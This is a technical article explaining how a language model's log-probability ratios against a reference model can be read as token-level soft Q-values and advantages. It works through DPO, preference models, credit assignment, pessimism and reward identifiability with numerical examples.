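# Language-model log-probability ratios read as token-level Q-functions

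## Text generation as a chain of decisions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates text by drawing tokens one after another. Developers first train the model on large bodies of text, then usually train it again to steer it towards responses that people like or that an automatic checker marks as correct. Much of this later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes higher-reward responses more likely. The procedure also penalizes the model for departing from the probabilities of the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage.

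Training penalizes departures from the reference model, so an optimally trained model departs only as far as the reward makes up for the penalty. This makes it possible to work backwards from the departure to the reward. The scaled log-ratio for a token is the logarithm of the trained model's probability for that token divided by the reference model's, multiplied by β, the strength of the penalty. For an optimal model, the sum of these scaled log-ratios over a response equals the reward of that response, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

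If we can read a trained model's reward off its probabilities in this way, we may also be able to choose responses using a deliberately low estimate of that reward. This would help because reward estimates rest on limited data, so a procedure that always picks the response with the highest estimate will tend to pick responses whose rewards are overestimated. Whether we can make such cautious estimates depends on what a log-ratio measures, both for a whole response and for a single token.

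### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step, an action taken in the current state brings a reward and leads to a next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, applied this model to text one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. If the state is "The capital of France is" and the action is "Paris", the next state is always "The capital of France is Paris". The language model is the policy, the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. A response ends when the model draws an end-of-sequence token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) then keeps the process in the same state, with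 no further reward.

When a language model generates a single response, the only randomness is in the model's own sampling. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so one can work out the token's value from the value of that state. A robot's wheels, by contrast, may slip when they turn, so its designers have to average over the places where it could end up. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that transitions are no longer deterministic once a model uses tools or converses over several turns, because replies from outside become part of the state.

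An outcome reward gives the last token the score of the whole response and every other token zero. A per-token reward gives a score at each position. Process rewards fall between the two. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe them as scores given at the ends of reasoning steps. With an outcome reward, the entire response can also be treated as one large action with a single reward, which is known as a bandit problem. In standard practice, as Rafailov and colleagues observe, developers learn the reward as if the response were a single action, then estimate values token by token when they train the model on that reward.

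### The reference model and β

The training objective puts the reward and the charge into one formula. For a prompt x, the trained model π should maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here y is a response drawn from π, r(x, y) is its reward, E denotes the average over such responses, and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π concentrates on responses that are unlikely under π_ref. Because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the log ratio is a sum with one term per token.

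β sets the price. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that everything adds up to one; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses. With β = 1, a response worth one more unit of reward than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. A response that has probability zero under the reference model keeps probability zero at any β.

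The reference model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), staying near it is meant to prevent loss of fluency and reward hacking, in which a model collects reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. There is also a statistical reason to stay near it, because a learned reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). The KL penalty is thus already a blunt form of caution, since it penalizes distance from the reference model whether or not the reward estimate at that distance is accurate.

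### Values, plain and soft

Suppose a model is prompted to compute 17 × 24, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the response so far is "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 =". For simplicity, assume that each number is one token and that only two continuations are possible. The model writes "68" with probability 0.7 and then reaches the right answer nine times in ten. It writes "58" with probability 0.3 and then corrects the error and reaches the right answer one time in ten.

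The Q-value of a token is the average reward that follows if the model writes that token and then continues as usual. Here it is 0.9 for "68" and 0.1 for "58". The value of the state is the average reward before the token is known, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The advantage of a token is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so +0.24 for "68" and −0.56 for "58". *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives these standard definitions for any policy, with later rewards discounted, but work on language models mostly omits the discount. Under the best possible policy, the value of the state would be 1, because that policy would write "68" and get every later token right.

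"Soft" values bring in the charge for departing from a default policy, here the reference model. The soft value V(s) is the best achievable reward minus KL penalty from state s onwards. The soft Q-value Q(s, a) is the reward for token a plus the soft value of the state that follows, before the KL charge for a itself. (Rafailov and colleagues fold a term for the reference model into Q, which changes the numbers and leaves the optimal policy alone.) The two are connected by

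V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

where the sum runs over all tokens a. The formula behaves as a softened maximum. Let the reference model have the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 from the example, and hold the two Q-values at 0.9 and 0.1. For very large β the soft value is the plain average, 0.66, because any departure costs too much. At β = 1 it is 0.72, and the optimal policy writes "68" with probability 0.84. At β = 0.1 it is 0.86, and the policy writes "68" practically always. As β goes to zero the soft value approaches the larger of the two fixed Q-values, 0.9.

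The soft advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). At β = 1, it is 0.18 for "68" and −0.62 for "58". For an optimal policy, it equals the log-ratio, which for "68" is log(0.84/0.70) = 0.18.

Holding the Q-values fixed was a simplification, because they also change with β. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a continuation's value includes the KL penalties on later tokens. When the reward comes only at the end, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the soft Q-value as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations. The soft Q-value is therefore not the trained model's average score, but a summary of the reference model's continuations that gives more weight to the good ones, especially when β is small.

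### Learning from comparisons

A checker can mark a multiplication. For qualities such as helpfulness there is no checker, so developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model connects these choices to a reward:

P( y_w preferred to y_l | x ) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The prompt is x, the preferred response is y_w ("w" for win), the rejected response is y_l ("l" for loss), and r is a reward that nobody observes directly. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent, and 3 gives 95 per cent. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

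The older method fits a separate reward model to such comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate model. It puts the log-ratio of the response in the place of r and trains the language model itself on the comparisons, by minimising

−E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

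In this loss, π_θ is the model being trained, with adjustable parameters θ, π_ref is the fixed reference model, and β is the same penalty weight as before. E is now an average over the recorded triples of prompt x, preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, and σ is again the logistic function. Training usually starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and the model gives each response in a pair a probability of 1/2 of being preferred. The loss falls as the preferred response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected response's. The trained model's implicit reward is the reward, computed from its log-ratios, for which the model would be optimal.

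The loss contains the probabilities of whole responses and has no term for individual tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that, as a result, every token's log-probability within a response receives the same weight in the update.

### Why credit for single tokens matters

Credit assignment is the task of dividing credit or blame for a whole response among its tokens. It becomes harder as responses grow. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, puts a solution to a school-level word problem at about 500 tokens and solutions to hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on one such contest. Marking a response of that length "wrong" doesn't show where the mistake is. Common methods such as GRPO, which scores several responses to the same prompt against each other, assign the same advantage to every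 token of a response. If a 500-token solution fails because of one wrong token, the update also lowers the probability of the other 499. These errors partly cancel over many responses, so the approach can still work on shorter texts, as Zhang reports, though he calls it crude.

Token-level advantages would do better. In a deterministic process with an outcome reward, a token's advantage is the change in value from the state before it to the state after it, and *OPPO* (2026) uses the fact that these changes add up to the final reward minus the starting value. Suppose the model in the multiplication example began with a 0.60 chance of success, wrote "58", and ended with a wrong answer. The advantages then sum to −0.60, and "58" accounts for −0.56 of that.

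Getting such values normally requires sampling many continuations from each position or training another model to predict them. Log-ratios take little extra computation, since they need only the probabilities that two existing models assign to a finished text. Much of the interest in them comes from this difference.

### Pessimism

A developer has to choose between two ways of answering a common query, and has records of whether past users were satisfied. The first way satisfied 280 of 400 users, an average of 0.70. The second satisfied 3 of 4, an average of 0.75. The second estimate is higher, but four trials are poor evidence, since a way of answering that satisfies only half of users would do at least this well nearly a third of the time.

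Pessimism means ranking options by a lower bound instead of the best guess. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) subtract a penalty from each option's average. The penalty is √( log(2A/δ) / (2n) ), where A is the number of options, n is the number of trials of that option, and δ is the accepted risk that at least one bound fails, so it shrinks as trials accumulate. With two options and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 for the first answer and 0.68 for the second. The lower bounds are 0.63 and 0.07, so the developer keeps the first answer.

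More data do not necessarily remove the need for this. Chen and colleagues consider two options with average rewards of 1 and 0, where every reward has noise of standard deviation 1. The records contain many trials of the good option and a single trial of the bad one. Choosing the option with the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 of reward in expectation, however long the records grow, because every new trial is of the good option. Choosing by the lower bound loses, with high probability, at most twice the penalty on the best option, so the guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the data sample that option. But if the second answer in the developer's records really is better, choosing by the lower bound from fixed records will not reveal it.

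In language models, the options are responses or tokens. Hardly any long response occurs twice in a dataset, so counting trials cannot measure uncertainty, and another method is needed.

### What a bound on a token's value would need

A lower bound on a token's value makes sense only if that value is well defined, which is not obvious. People compared whole responses, and different ways of dividing a reward among the tokens can fit the same comparisons equally well. Whether the value is well defined depends on the algebra and on what the training data determine, and experiments on a finished model cannot settle it alone.

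The log-ratio is the soft advantage for the reward under which the model is optimal, and that implicit reward may differ from the intended one. Checking this requires an independent measurement, such as the share of good endings among many continuations sampled with the token and without it. Zhang counts policy ratios among the proxies that need calibration against such a target before anyone treats them as credit.

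One can also test whether a token's value is stable by retraining with another random seed, another sample of comparisons or another β, and measuring how much the token's log-ratio changes. The spread between runs measures only the part of the error that varies from run to run, so it is not a reliable margin of error for a pessimistic bound, even though it is easy to compute. Ten models trained on the same biased comparisons can produce nearly the same wrong value, and the margin would then be too small and the bound false.

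## How a language model can be read as an optimal soft Q-function

The equality between a log-ratio and a soft advantage holds for the choice of a single token. Applying it backwards from the end of a response to its prompt extends it to the whole text. The proof doesn't use human preference data, which matter later, when training has to select one reward among many.

### From one choice to a whole response

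Suppose the soft Q-value Q(s, a) of every token in a state s is already available. A policy π that draws the next token in that state earns, on average and after the KL charge,

Σ π(a|s) [ Q(s, a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ]

where the sum runs over all tokens. To find the policy that earns most, consider the candidate

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

Here V(s) is the soft value, β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), which is exactly the number that makes the candidate's probabilities add up to one. Solving the candidate's formula for Q(s, a) and putting the result into the average turns the average into

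V(s) − β · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

The KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy and V(s) is its value. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* gives this argument, which also holds when the choice is a whole response.

The Q-values themselves come from the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

where s′ is the state s with the token a added, and V is zero once the response has ended. The Q-value of a last token is just its reward. These Q-values give the soft values of the states one step earlier, which in turn give the Q-values of the tokens leading there, and so on back to the prompt.

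Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* now gives the identity on which everything else rests:

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's log-ratio is its reward plus the change in soft value that it brings about. In the sum over a response, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign, for the token that leads to it, and once with a minus sign, for the token that follows. These terms cancel. What remains is

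Σ β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = total reward − V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two responses. The DPO loss can therefore use log-ratios in place of rewards without computing V.

For example, suppose every response consists of two tokens, each either a or b. The reference model writes each with probability 1/2, β is 1, and the reward, which comes with the second token, is 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb. The soft value is log( (e² + e⁰)/2 ) = 1.434 after a, log( (e¹ + e¹)/2 ) = 1 after b, and log( (e^1.434 + e¹)/2 ) = 1.240 at the prompt. The log-ratio for the first token is therefore 1.434 − 1.240 = 0.194 if it is a and 1 − 1.240 = −0.240 if it is b.

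| Response | Reward | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, second token | Sum | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 | 0.534 |
| ab | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | 0.072 |
| ba | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 |
| bb | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 |

Each sum equals the reward minus 1.240. This constant is the optimal policy's average reward, 1.462, minus its KL penalty, 0.222.

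Two entries are easy to misread. The second token of ba collects a reward of 1 but has a log-ratio of 0, because the state before it already had a soft value of 1. The first token a has a positive log-ratio, even though the reference model's average reward is 1 after either a or b. The soft value is higher after a because the optimal policy can then favour aa over ab, whereas after b both choices give the same reward.

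Rafailov and colleagues define Q as the Q used here plus β log π_ref(a|s). Their optimal policy is then exp((Q − V)/β), without the factor π_ref, and their V is β log Σ exp(Q/β). In the example, their Q-values for the first token are 0.741 and 0.307 instead of 1.434 and 1, each lower by log 2. The soft values and log-ratios are unchanged. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (*ShiQ*, 2025) prove both versions and show that they lead to the same policy. They prefer to put the reference term inside Q because a developer can then sample from the trained model without also loading the reference model.

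### Soft values as averages over continuations

The exponential-average formula from the previous section, for a reward that comes only at the end, is now easy to derive. Dividing the soft value by β and exponentiating gives

exp( V(s)/β ) = Σ π_ref(a|s) exp( V(s′)/β )

for every state before the last token. So exp(V/β) in one state is the plain average of exp(V/β) over the states that may come next, when the reference model chooses the token. Applying this repeatedly until the response ends gives

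V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp( R/β ) | s ]

where R is the final reward and the average runs over the reference model's continuations from s. In the example, the average of e², e⁰, e¹ and e¹ is 3.456, and its logarithm is 1.240, as before.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula in the opposite direction. It starts with the optimal distribution over whole responses and sums over the tokens still to come to get the optimal probability of each next token. Optimizing whole responses and optimizing token by token therefore have the same solution.

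A token's log-ratio under the optimal policy is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) after the token divided by the average before it. For example, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1, wrong answers contribute almost nothing to either average. The log-ratio is then close to 0.1 times the logarithm of the reference model's success rate after the token divided by its success rate before. A token that raises this rate from 0.2 to 0.4 and one that raises it from 0.5 to 1 both have a log-ratio of 0.069, although their ordinary advantages are 0.2 and 0.5. At small β, log-ratios measure proportional improvement, so comparing them with sampled success rates requires converting one scale into the other.

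Sampling can also miss most of a soft value. Suppose one continuation in a million has a reward of 2, the rest have 0, and β is again 0.1. The soft value is 0.62, nearly all of it from the rare continuation, yet a thousand sampled continuations would almost certainly give an estimate of 0. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* includes the same warning that rare high rewards can determine the average when β is small.

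### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1

The identity gives a policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues provide two results for the opposite direction, which is needed to read a reward off a finished model.

By Lemma 1, for a fixed reference model and β, each reward function has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and each Q-function belongs to exactly one reward function. The reward can be computed from Q as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), because Q determines V. To prove that two different rewards cannot have the same Q-function, start at the ends of all responses and work backwards to the first place where the rewards differ. Everything after that place is identical, so V(s′) is identical, and the two Q-values must differ by as much as the rewards do. The proof requires that text only grows. A robot can return to a place it has been, so the value of that place depends partly on itself, and the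 proof has no end to start from.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove the same correspondence for responses up to a fixed maximum length. They also point out that recovering per-token rewards from a Q-function takes computation proportional to the length of the response, whereas computing the Q-function from a reward requires visiting every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens. Training approximates the Q-function without that enumeration.

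Theorem 1 treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping, meaning by the change in some function of the state. Under the theorem, every such class of rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry model contains one of the form β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s), for some policy π. The same holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. The proof starts with any reward in the class and its optimal policy. By the identity, that policy's log-ratio is the reward plus V(s′) − V(s). The added term is the change in a function of the state, so the log-ratio is in the same class. In the example, aa is preferred to ba with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73 under the original reward, and the log-ratios give the same probability, σ(0.760 + 0.240).

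The theorem assumes that both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt and run to the end, where the value is zero. Under those conditions, DPO can restrict its search to rewards that are log-ratios without loss of generality.

The algebra predates its use on language models. As Rafailov and colleagues recount, Ziebart gave the exponential form of the optimal policy in 2010, and Nachum and colleagues made related derivations for control problems in 2017. In 2021, Garg and colleagues mapped Q-functions back to rewards to learn from demonstrations, but they needed a discount on later rewards. In 2023, Watson and colleagues derived the log-ratio as a reward they called "coherent", also for learning from demonstrations. The work on language models added a one-to-one map that needs no discount, and a proof that the log-ratio reward leads to the same preferences as the original reward.

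### Logits are not log-ratios

Rafailov and colleagues conclude from Lemma 1 that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They use the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each possible next token, as the Q-values. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Adding a constant such as 5 to every logit in a state does not change the probabilities, so a model's behaviour determines its Q-values only up to a free offset in each state, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge.

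The offset changes what a reader would conclude about single tokens. Suppose the uniform reference model from the example has logits (0, 0) at the prompt, (3, 3) after a, and (0, 0) after b. Each pair gives both tokens probability 1/2. Read as Q-values in Rafailov and colleagues' notation, these logits imply a reward of −3 for a and 0 for b as the first token, then 3.69 for either token after a and 0.69 for either token after b. Every response still totals 0.69, so the implied preferences are sensible. But the apparent penalty on a as the first token comes entirely from the offset, which has no effect on what the model writes.

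Log-ratios, by contrast, cannot be shifted by a constant. The model's probabilities add up to one, so the average of exp(log-ratio/β) under the reference model must equal 1 in every state. In the example above, an untrained copy of the reference model has a log-ratio of 0 for every token, whatever its offsets. But log-ratios are advantages, so they compare tokens within a state and do not by themselves give the state's value. If the reward comes only at the end, the sum of the log-ratios over the first t tokens equals V of the current state minus V(prompt), which gives the current state's value up to a constant. If rewards also arrive along the way, the sum combines reward already collected with reward still expected.

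Clavier and colleagues encountered the offset when they wanted to train a model by making its logits satisfy the soft Bellman equation. When all rewards are zero, the reference model is already optimal, so training should not change it. But their loss was positive at the reference model's own logits because the offsets varied from state to state. Training would therefore have adjusted the offsets, which don't affect behaviour, and might have changed the probabilities in the process. They solved this by writing the equation in terms of the difference between the trained model's logits and the reference model's. Where that equation holds, β times the difference is the soft Q-value. DPO's loss contains only probabilities, so it doesn't impose this equation, and even the difference of logits keeps a free offset after DPO.

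Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rely on the logits in *LC-ERD*. They assume that the logits of a base model, one with no preference training, already form a soft Q-function, and they use them to derive a reward for each reasoning step. They regard that reward as flawed because it tracks how likely a step is more than whether it is sound, so they add a correction based on the model's successful attempts. In their formulas, the correction also cancels the soft values of the states, and with them the offsets, so the final reward contains only log-probabilities and divergences. The final reward therefore depends less on the initial assumption than it seems to, and their results are weak evidence for that assumption.

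### Testing the premises

The derivation assumes that transitions are deterministic, the reference model gives every token nonzero probability, the value at the end is zero, and the policy is optimal.

Tools with unpredictable results make transitions random, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* gives a minimal counterexample for this case. A model has only one possible action, after which chance decides between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. The value is 1/2, and the log-ratio is 0 because the model has no choice. The reward minus the value is either +1/2 or −1/2, so the log-ratios no longer add up to it. The formula with the exponential average also fails. At β = 1 it gives 0.62, which would be correct only if the policy could make the reward of 1 more likely. A Bellman equation that averages over the tool's possible replies remains valid, and a single log-ratio can still be read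 as Q − V, but the result for the sum over the response, which DPO uses, no longer holds.

Full support is easier to satisfy. As Cohen and colleagues note, a softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every ordinary language model gives every token a positive probability. Sampling rules that discard all but the most likely tokens can break this condition. If such a rule prevented the reference model in the example from ever writing a after a, no policy with a finite KL penalty could produce aa, and the reward of 2 for aa would not affect any log-ratio. The probabilities in the formula must come from the reference model as it is actually defined, including the cut-off if it has one.

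The final value is zero by convention, provided that responses end. A response that hits a length limit may stop mid-sentence, but Clavier and colleagues treat the limit as an ending and give the reward there, so the algebra still holds. Scoring a fragment as if it were complete, however, can produce a false reward. In the example, the log-ratio after the single token a is 0.194. Anyone who treated a as a finished response with a final value of zero would infer a reward of 1.434, which is actually the soft value of the possible continuations.

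Optimality is the premise most open to doubt. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves that log-ratios equal soft advantages when the fit is exact, but adds that the theorem does not describe the outcome of training a neural network. Halfway through training, a model's log-ratios are soft advantages for a different reward from the one it is being trained on.

A training method may be carried out perfectly and still produce a policy other than the optimal one. One method in the same paper raises each token's probability according to its ordinary advantage, computed from the average score of the policy that generated the data. Suppose that policy is the uniform reference model of the example. Its average score is 1 after either first token, so both first tokens have an advantage of zero and a single exact update leaves their probabilities at 1/2. The update changes the second-token probabilities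 after a to 0.88 and 0.12, the same as in the optimal policy. The log-ratios of aa then add up to 0.566 and those of ba to 0, but the rewards differ by 1, so these log-ratios are not soft advantages for the intended reward.

### Every model is optimal for some reward

If two models give every token a positive probability, either can serve as the reference. When each token's reward is the log-ratio of the other model's probability to the reference's, the soft value is zero in every state and the other model is exactly optimal for that reward. This holds however well or badly the other model was trained, and even if it was never trained.

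Suppose a reference model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with probability 0.90 and "Lyon" with probability 0.01, and a damaged copy has these probabilities swapped. At β = 1, the damaged copy is optimal for a reward of 4.5 for "Lyon" and −4.5 for "Paris". Blondel and colleagues show why every model is optimal for some reward. In text generation, the soft Bellman equation follows from the chain rule of probability, which splits any distribution over sequences into a product of next-token probabilities. Satisfying the equation therefore shows only that a model is a probability distribution.

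Training on preferences determines which reward the model is optimal for. If people prefer "Paris", the damaged copy predicts their choice with probability σ(−9), about one in 8,000. Its DPO loss on that comparison is 9.0, against 0.69 for a model that has not moved from the reference. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the model from absurd rewards towards ones that explain the comparisons. By Theorem 1, it can do so without leaving the set of log-ratios.

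This reply is sound, but it replaces a theorem with an empirical claim, which needs evidence about the particular model, its data and its training. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) criticise what DPO selects on different grounds. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, they prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if DPO or a similar loss improves a model on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must make the model worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal, meaning that it wrote responses in proportion to human preferences. Suppose people prefer one of two responses 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and the reference model already writes it with probability 0.73. At β = 1, the best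 policy under the KL-penalised objective writes it with probability 0.88.

Whether that counts as damage depends on the goal. Someone who wants responses to mirror the spread of human opinion has reason to object. But if we read log-ratios as values, the theory predicts the movement, because the better response has the higher reward, so a large log-ratio doesn't show that the reference model was wrong.

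### When the network cannot reach the optimum

Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 treat a model as a table that can hold any probability for any token in any state. A real network has a fixed number of parameters shared across all states, far fewer than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to represent the optimal policy.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Each setting of the parameters has its own implicit reward, and these are the only rewards the network can express. If the true reward is not among them, DPO finds the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is averaged over pairs of responses, with each pair weighted by the number of times people compared it. Two datasets with equally honest answers but different pairs can therefore produce different implicit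 rewards, and collecting more answers in the same proportions does not remove the difference.

Their example has one prompt, three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ. The model's probabilities for the responses are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response probability 1/3. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to match people's usual preference for the first.

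With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1. The probability of the second response, the best of the three, falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. The log-ratios are about 0.97, −1.03 and −0.03. They are still exact soft advantages, but for a reward function that gives the best response the lowest value. Fitting a separate reward model first and then optimizing the same one-parameter policy against it would have moved θ in the opposite direction.

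The example is a serious objection because it doesn't depend on noisy answers or on responses missing from the reference model. It is less clear how much the problem affects large networks, because the analysis is an approximation for large β, where the model stays near the reference, and a model with one parameter is an extreme case. Gopalan and colleagues also modified DPO by adding auxiliary variables, which let the implicit reward move, in a controlled way, outside the set the network can represent. On real language models, the modified method matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. That would be expected if the limitation matters in practice, but the extra freedom in the loss could also help for other reasons.

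A separate reward model can do better or worse than DPO, depending on what the reward model and the policy can each express. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares DPO with the two-stage method, which trains a reward model first, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy cannot express the optimum, the two-stage method finds the best available policy and DPO may miss it. Drawing fresh comparisons during training does not always close the gap. If instead the policy can express the optimum but the reward model cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the optimum and the two-stage method may fail. The second case is plausible because developers have used reward models much smaller than the policy. One well-known system used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and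 a policy with 175 billion.

With limited data, DPO can do worse than a separate reward model, even when the network can express everything it needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that searches for a few relevant features can reduce its error to roughly k log(d)/n. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the second error is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. A DPO model's log-ratios may therefore estimate a simple reward poorly, even though the algebra connecting them to a reward is exact.

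## What preference data fix about token values and what they leave open

A log-ratio differs from a token's true value partly because networks are limited and samples are small, and partly because of the kind of data used. People compare finished responses to the same prompt, and these comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward for that prompt, where in the response the reward arises, or the quality of any response that nobody compared. Separately, a token's value depends on which policy is assumed to write the rest of the text, and this assumption differs between soft values and ordinary credit assignment.

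### The level of reward for a prompt

The log-ratios of a response add up to its reward minus V(prompt). In the earlier example with two-token responses, a uniform reference model and β = 1, aa has a reward of 2, ab has 0, and ba and bb have 1 each. Adding 10 to all four rewards raises V(prompt) from 1.240 to 11.240 but leaves every log-ratio and every predicted choice unchanged. A prompt with four excellent responses can therefore lead to the same comparisons and the same trained model as one with four terrible responses.

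A response whose log-ratio is 0 has a reward equal to V(prompt), which is a soft average of the rewards of the responses the reference model would write. A developer can't tell from this whether the response is good enough to send, or whether it is better than a response to some other prompt. With exact log-ratios, one outside score per prompt would be enough to determine V(prompt). If an assessor scores ab at 0, V(prompt) must be 0 + 1.240, and the rewards of the other three responses can then be calculated.

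The offset cancels only when both responses follow exactly the same context. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores computed by showing a model a hint, such as a reference solution, and measuring how its token probabilities change. The paper points out that the offset depends on the hint, so responses scored with different hints may have different offsets. Separately trained models can also have different offsets, so anyone combining their estimates has to align the offsets first.

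Comparisons determine the size of reward differences if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. For example, if 73 per cent prefer aa to ba, the difference is 1. This depends on people sometimes choosing the worse response. If everybody always chose the better one, any positive difference would fit, and even unlimited data would give little more than an ordering. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons of this kind contain more information about the reward than noiseless ones.

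### Where the reward was earned

Suppose the developer gives the reward of 1 for ba and bb as soon as the model writes b, instead of at the end. Each response's total reward stays the same. For the response ba, the two schemes compare as follows.

| Quantity | Reward at the end | Reward for b at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first token, b | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for the second token, a | 1 | 0 |
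| Soft value after b | 1 | 0 |
| Soft Q-value of the first token | 1 | 1 |
| Soft Q-value of the second token | 1 | 0 |
| Log-ratio of the first token | −0.240 | −0.240 |
| Log-ratio of the second token | 0 | 0 |

Giving the reward early moves the 1 from the soft value after b to the reward for b. The log-ratio contains the sum of the two, which stays the same, so nobody could tell from the optimal policy which scheme the developer used.

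The change from one scheme to the other is an instance of potential-based shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. In the example, Φ is 1 after b and 0 in every other state. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in any Markov decision process. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only reward change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the process.

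In text generation, every way of moving reward around within responses is shaping, because only one path leads from the prompt to each prefix. Let Φ of a prefix be the total reward along that path under the new scheme minus the total under the old one. Each further token changes Φ by the difference between its two rewards, so the formula holds at every step. Φ is zero at the prompt and, if the totals agree, at the end of every response. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for processes in which several paths can lead to the same state. They also show that shaping lowers all soft Q-values in a state by Φ(s). The soft value falls by the same amount, so the soft advantages, and therefore the log-ratios, do not change.

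Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, instead assume that an agent's soft-optimal policy is known exactly and ask which rewards could explain it. They find that for any value function, exactly one reward function produces both that value function and the observed policy. The same is true over a fixed number of steps, once the values at the end are given. In the example, the model chooses between two tokens in each of three states, so there are six per-token rewards. The policy supplies three independent numbers, one for each state. The three that remain free are V(prompt), which is the missing level, and the soft values after a and after b, which determine where the reward falls. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that rewards on paths the optimal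 policy has no chance of taking also remain free.

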